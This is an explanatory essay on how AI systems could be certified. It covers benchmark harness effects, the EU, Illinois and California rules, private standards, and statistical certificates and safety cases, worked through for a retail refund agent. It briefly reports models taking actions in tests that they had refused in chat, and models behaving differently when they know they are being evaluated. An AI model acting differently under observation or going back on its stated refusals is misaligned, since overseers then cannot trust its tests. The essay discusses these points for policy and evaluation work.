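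The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. Astra's best score there was 62.7%, in a run that cost $26,098. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. Its best score there was 99.9%, in a run that cost $18,817. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, which is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard one.

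ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the other harness to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it, so neither score is the true one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that tests should use the settings customers get in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product. With those settings, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games instead of 13.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is sound for people who use those products. A customer who builds a harness that discards old reasoning may get a score closer to the lower one.

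Comparisons are misleading when they leave out the harness. TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Changing the harness accounted for 37 points of that 92-point difference.

A certificate of ability should name the model version, the harness and the settings, all of which should match what the buyer will use. To certify that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, testers should instead use the strongest harness that a determined user could build, because the model may fail with a plain harness at something it could do with a stronger one.

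*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that safety is a property of the whole deployment, not of the model. The deployment includes the documents the model retrieves, its tools and the people who are supposed to supervise it. The paper is a perspective piece without new data, but the tests in which models took actions they had refused in chat support its argument.

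### What the European Union assesses

The EU's AI Act comes closest to certifying a system for a particular use. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who can borrow money. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements in light of its intended purpose. According to a summary by The Art of Service, the provider does this itself for most of the uses on the Act's list. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

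Under the Act, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. The European Commission's *Recital 128* treats a high-risk system as new if its intended purpose changes. Changes that a system makes by learning in use do not require a new assessment if the provider planned them and documented them at the first assessment. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a certificate from an outside assessor to four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and lets the assessor suspend or withdraw it earlier.

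The Act doesn't put a number on acceptable risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes this as the main gap in AI regulation generally. Two providers with very different failure rates could both pass, and a buyer couldn't tell which had the lower rate.

General-purpose models have separate rules. Developers of the largest ones must evaluate them, including by red-teaming, and reduce serious risks, but the developers don't receive a certificate that the model is fit for any particular work.

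### What Illinois and California assess

An Illinois act signed in July 2026 will require some AI developers to hire an independent auditor to audit the company, starting in 2028. This requirement goes further than the laws of California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It applies to developers of the largest models if their annual revenue is above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

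Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. An auditor reads the unredacted documents, then reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the law. A developer that chose lax thresholds and followed them could get a clean report.

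The audit also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. An AI agent that paid $10 million to fraudsters would fall far below that threshold. Audits are also annual, so a developer could release several models between reports.

Two California laws signed in September 2026 deal with the auditors. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which will propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply. No developer has to hire one, and the state must publish a statement that it isn't endorsing any AI system. The second, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), allows only registered auditors to sell certain AI audits from January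 2029 and bars them from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it.

In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney presents his bill, SB 813, as California "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks". The law creates a way to recognise assessors, but it doesn't itself produce any assessments. Under an earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, auditors could have assessed models against an "advanced safety standard". The legislature removed the state's own standards in August, so two designated auditors may use different ones, and their clean reports may mean different things.

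The Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed the bill partly because applicants for designation need no minimum experience and no independent validation of their methods. The criticism is fair, although the group's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which have an interest in avoiding audits. The designation is itself a certificate, and it could predict good auditing as poorly as a written towing test predicted good towing. The agency could check by having applicants audit systems with known flaws, and developers can test their red teams the same way.

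### Private standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A company can have an outside body certify that it has an AI policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects its mistakes. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for any system. A well-run company can still sell a poor product, so the certificate does not show that the product works well.

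AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for such agents. Assessors look at a company's safeguards and test the agent, for example by trying to make it leak data or misuse its tools. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a good reason to test it properly. However, the start-up also gains if more companies want certificates, and nobody has yet published evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses.

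| Scheme | What it assesses | Main evidence | When it needs renewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | A system for its intended purpose | Technical documents and quality management, usually checked by the provider | After a substantial modification, or after four or five years if an outside assessor issued a certificate |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance with the law | Internal records and controls | Every year |
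| California SB 813 | An organisation that audits AI | Its qualifications, methods and independence | The state can suspend or end a designation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | Policies, risk assessments and internal audits | Usually every three years, with yearly checks |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its safeguards | Company controls and tests of the agent | Every year, with tests each quarter |

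### Automated cars and ships

Transport regulators have had to approve machines that act by themselves in public, and they use more than one kind of test. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 the RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. This calculation applies the 3/*n* bound to miles, and a major software change could mean starting the count again.

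The United Nations' method for approving automated driving combines several kinds of evidence. Track tests show how the car handles a few dangerous situations, such as another car cutting in. Simulation covers thousands of variations on these situations, and assessors can check how realistic the simulator is by comparing some simulated runs with the track results. Drives on public roads expose the car to unscripted traffic. Assessors also audit how the manufacturer manages safety, and the manufacturer has to report what happens once the cars are on sale.

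The first UN regulation for these approvals, from 2020, covered only lane keeping at up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Two years later, an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. If a software update affects the approved functions, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority.

IMO's code for autonomous ships, which is voluntary at first, also begins with the operating conditions. The applicant defines an "operational envelope", which includes the waters, weather and traffic in which the ship can run itself, and plans what the ship will do if it leaves the envelope, such as stopping or handing control to someone ashore.

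AI agents would also benefit from an operating envelope, the set of conditions a certificate covers, but it is harder to monitor whether an agent is still within it. A car can detect that it has left the motorway and a ship can measure the wind, but a customer service agent may be unable to tell that a polite person asking about an order is a thief.

### A support agent gets access to payments

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to answer questions about orders. The agent can look up an order but can't change anything. After six months without serious trouble, the retailer connects the agent to the payment system so it can issue refunds.

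The model is the same, but a mistake that used to produce a wrong sentence can now send money to the wrong person. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "action amplification". The change would affect four kinds of certificate differently.

### A general certificate

An authority could test a model once on a broad set of benchmarks and certify it for general use. The best argument for this is that a small shop can't test a model itself, but thousands of shops could share the cost of one good set of tests. Benchmark scores also correlate fairly well with one another, so the result would help predict performance on work that the benchmarks left out.

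The main weakness of this certificate is that it stays valid when the retailer connects payments, because the model hasn't changed. The retailer would know that it had bought a capable model, but hardly anything about how often the agent refunds orders that never existed. A general certificate is useful for excluding weak models at the start, and it should state that this is its only use.

### A certificate for each use

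Alternatively, the authority could certify each use separately, much as mariners have endorsements and pilots have type ratings. The agent's certificate would cover questions about orders and would lapse when the retailer connected the agent to payments, so nobody would have to guess whether the old tests still applied.

A lot depends on how the certificate describes the use. If a provider under the EU's rules had given the intended purpose as "customer service", it could argue that this had always included refunds. (An agent like this one probably isn't on the high-risk list, so the provider may not need an assessment.) It would be better to list permissions, because an auditor can check them in the software without having to interpret a purpose. For example, the certificate could state that the agent may read order records but may not change them or move money.

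There are too many combinations of permissions to certify each one separately. Five tools that a retailer can switch on or off give 32 combinations, and ten languages make that 320. An authority would have to group them by how much harm they allow. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest letting an agent take low-risk actions by itself, requiring a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and requiring a separate check for high-risk ones. They also want the software that authorises an action to be separate from the model that proposes it.

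This separation makes a much firmer kind of certificate possible. Suppose the payment system rejects any automatic refund that is above $100 or would take the day's total above $5,000. However badly the model behaves, automatic refunds can't cost the retailer more than $5,000 a day. An auditor can confirm this by examining an ordinary program, which is far easier than predicting a model's behaviour. The certificate could state this limit, but it wouldn't show that the refunds go to the right customers.

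### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl propose a certificate with a number on it. A public authority decides how often a system may fail and over what range of inputs. They compare this to a speed limit, which also reflects a decision about how many accidents society will accept. Testers then estimate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is within what the authority allows. Updating the system or changing the range of inputs requires a new test.

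The testers start with inputs that the system classifies correctly, such as photographs of pedestrians for an automatic braking system. They make many small random changes to each one, such as adding glare, and record the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these values follow a bell curve, the testers can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the tests. They average the results over many inputs and add a margin of error.

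Testers can use the method without seeing inside the model, and anyone can repeat the test and show if the certificate is wrong. In one comparison with exact calculations on a small network, the method's estimates were off by less than 1%.

The braking example is much too ambitious, though. Levy and Perl set the limit at one failure in a billion operating hours, borrowed from aviation, and then compare it with a failure rate per changed image, which is a different quantity. They also use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality for the margin of error. If *t* is the margin and *α* the accepted chance of being wrong, the number of photographs is

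*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*t*²)

For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs. Testing them at a million per second would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept and say that validation on a real system still has to follow. Even for a limit of one failure in 1,000, the formula requires about 2.3 million inputs, whereas simply counting failures would require about 4,600 independent tests with no failures.

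For the support agent, the difficulties are more basic. Levy and Perl report that language models often fail the bell-curve check when testers add typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The method also covers only random variation, not deliberate attacks, which should be the retailer's main worry once the agent can pay out money.

One part of the proposal is useful even without the rest. Like Yu and colleagues, Levy and Perl weight the failure rate for each kind of input by how common it is:

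total failure rate = sum of (share of inputs × failure rate for those inputs)

Suppose the agent's certificate allows failures in 0.1% of conversations. The table uses invented figures and assumes that access to payments attracts more fraudsters.

| Kind of conversation | Failure rate | Share before payments | Share after payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 0.01% | 90% | 88% |
| Complaints and disputes | 0.1% | 9% | 9% |
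| Attempted fraud | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| **Total failure rate** | | **0.07%** | **0.17%** |

The agent would now exceed the limit, although it is no worse than before at any kind of conversation. A statistical certificate therefore has to state the mix of inputs as well as the failure rate, and someone has to keep checking that the mix hasn't changed.

### A safety case with monitoring

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil rigs have long asked operators for one. A retailer whose AI agent approves refunds might claim that wrongful refunds will cost less than $2,000 a month. It would support this with narrower claims, each needing its own evidence: the payment system enforces its limits, refunds go only to the card that paid, the agent wrongly approves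 fewer than one refund in 200, and staff will notice a sudden increase within a day.

The main advantage of a safety case is that a change to the system affects particular claims. The agent's original safety case would have included the claim that the agent can't change any records. Connecting it to payments makes that claim false, so the retailer knows which part of the argument has failed. It could keep its evidence about, say, the accuracy of delivery dates and focus its new tests on refunds.

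People can, however, write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The retailer's six months without serious trouble could encourage the same complacency. Whoever reviews a safety case should therefore be independent and try to prove it wrong.

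Monitoring can reveal mistakes in the argument after release. It also partly avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, because the evidence comes from real customers. The first months deserve the most attention, since many recalls of medical AI devices came early. But monitoring has to be thorough enough to find errors. Suppose the agent wrongly approves one refund in 200, so that about 50 of its first 10,000 refunds are wrong. If staff checked a random 1% of the 10,000, they would have a 61% chance of finding no errors. If they checked 10%, that chance would be under 1%. The retailer could also start by having staff approve every refund, then reduce the checks as evidence accumulates.

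The safety case deals best of the four designs with the payments example, largely because it can include the other three. Its evidence can include the limits in the payment system, a measured failure rate and the model's general test results. But a safety case is also the hardest design to summarise on a certificate, and a customer or insurer who sees only the word "approved" gains little from the quality of the argument behind it.

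### Cost, delay and the advantage to large firms

Few retailers could afford a full safety case for a chatbot. If an assessment costs $200,000, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $1 billion a year, but 10% for one that brings in $2 million. Certification could therefore leave the market to large firms even if their systems are no safer. Illinois avoids much of this problem by applying its audit requirement only to large developers.

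A voluntary scheme can still put pressure on all companies. Under SB 813, courts can treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence when someone claims that an AI system harmed them. The Business Software Alliance warns that companies may buy audits just to protect themselves in court. It would prefer mandatory risk management programmes and impact assessments. These cost less, but each company examines its own work, as most providers of high-risk systems do in the EU.

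Fees could also favour large auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A university team that is good at finding flaws might decide not to register.

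Delay is a problem because AI systems change often. If an assessment takes three months and the developer updates the model every two months, each certificate will describe a version that customers no longer use. Worse, a company might postpone a security fix to keep its certificate. An authority could allow urgent fixes immediately and require a test afterwards. It could also agree in advance which changes don't need a new assessment, as the EU does for systems that keep learning. For routine updates, Levy and Perl favour automatic tests that anyone can repeat, which seems right for failures that happen often enough to be counted.

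Sharing evidence would reduce cost and delay. The model's developer could publish one set of results on refusals, languages and tool use for named harnesses, and an independent body could check them. The retailer would then have to test only what it added, such as the connection to its payment system and the limit on refunds. SB 813 takes a small step in this direction by directing the agency to accept existing audits, where practicable, if they meet its requirements.
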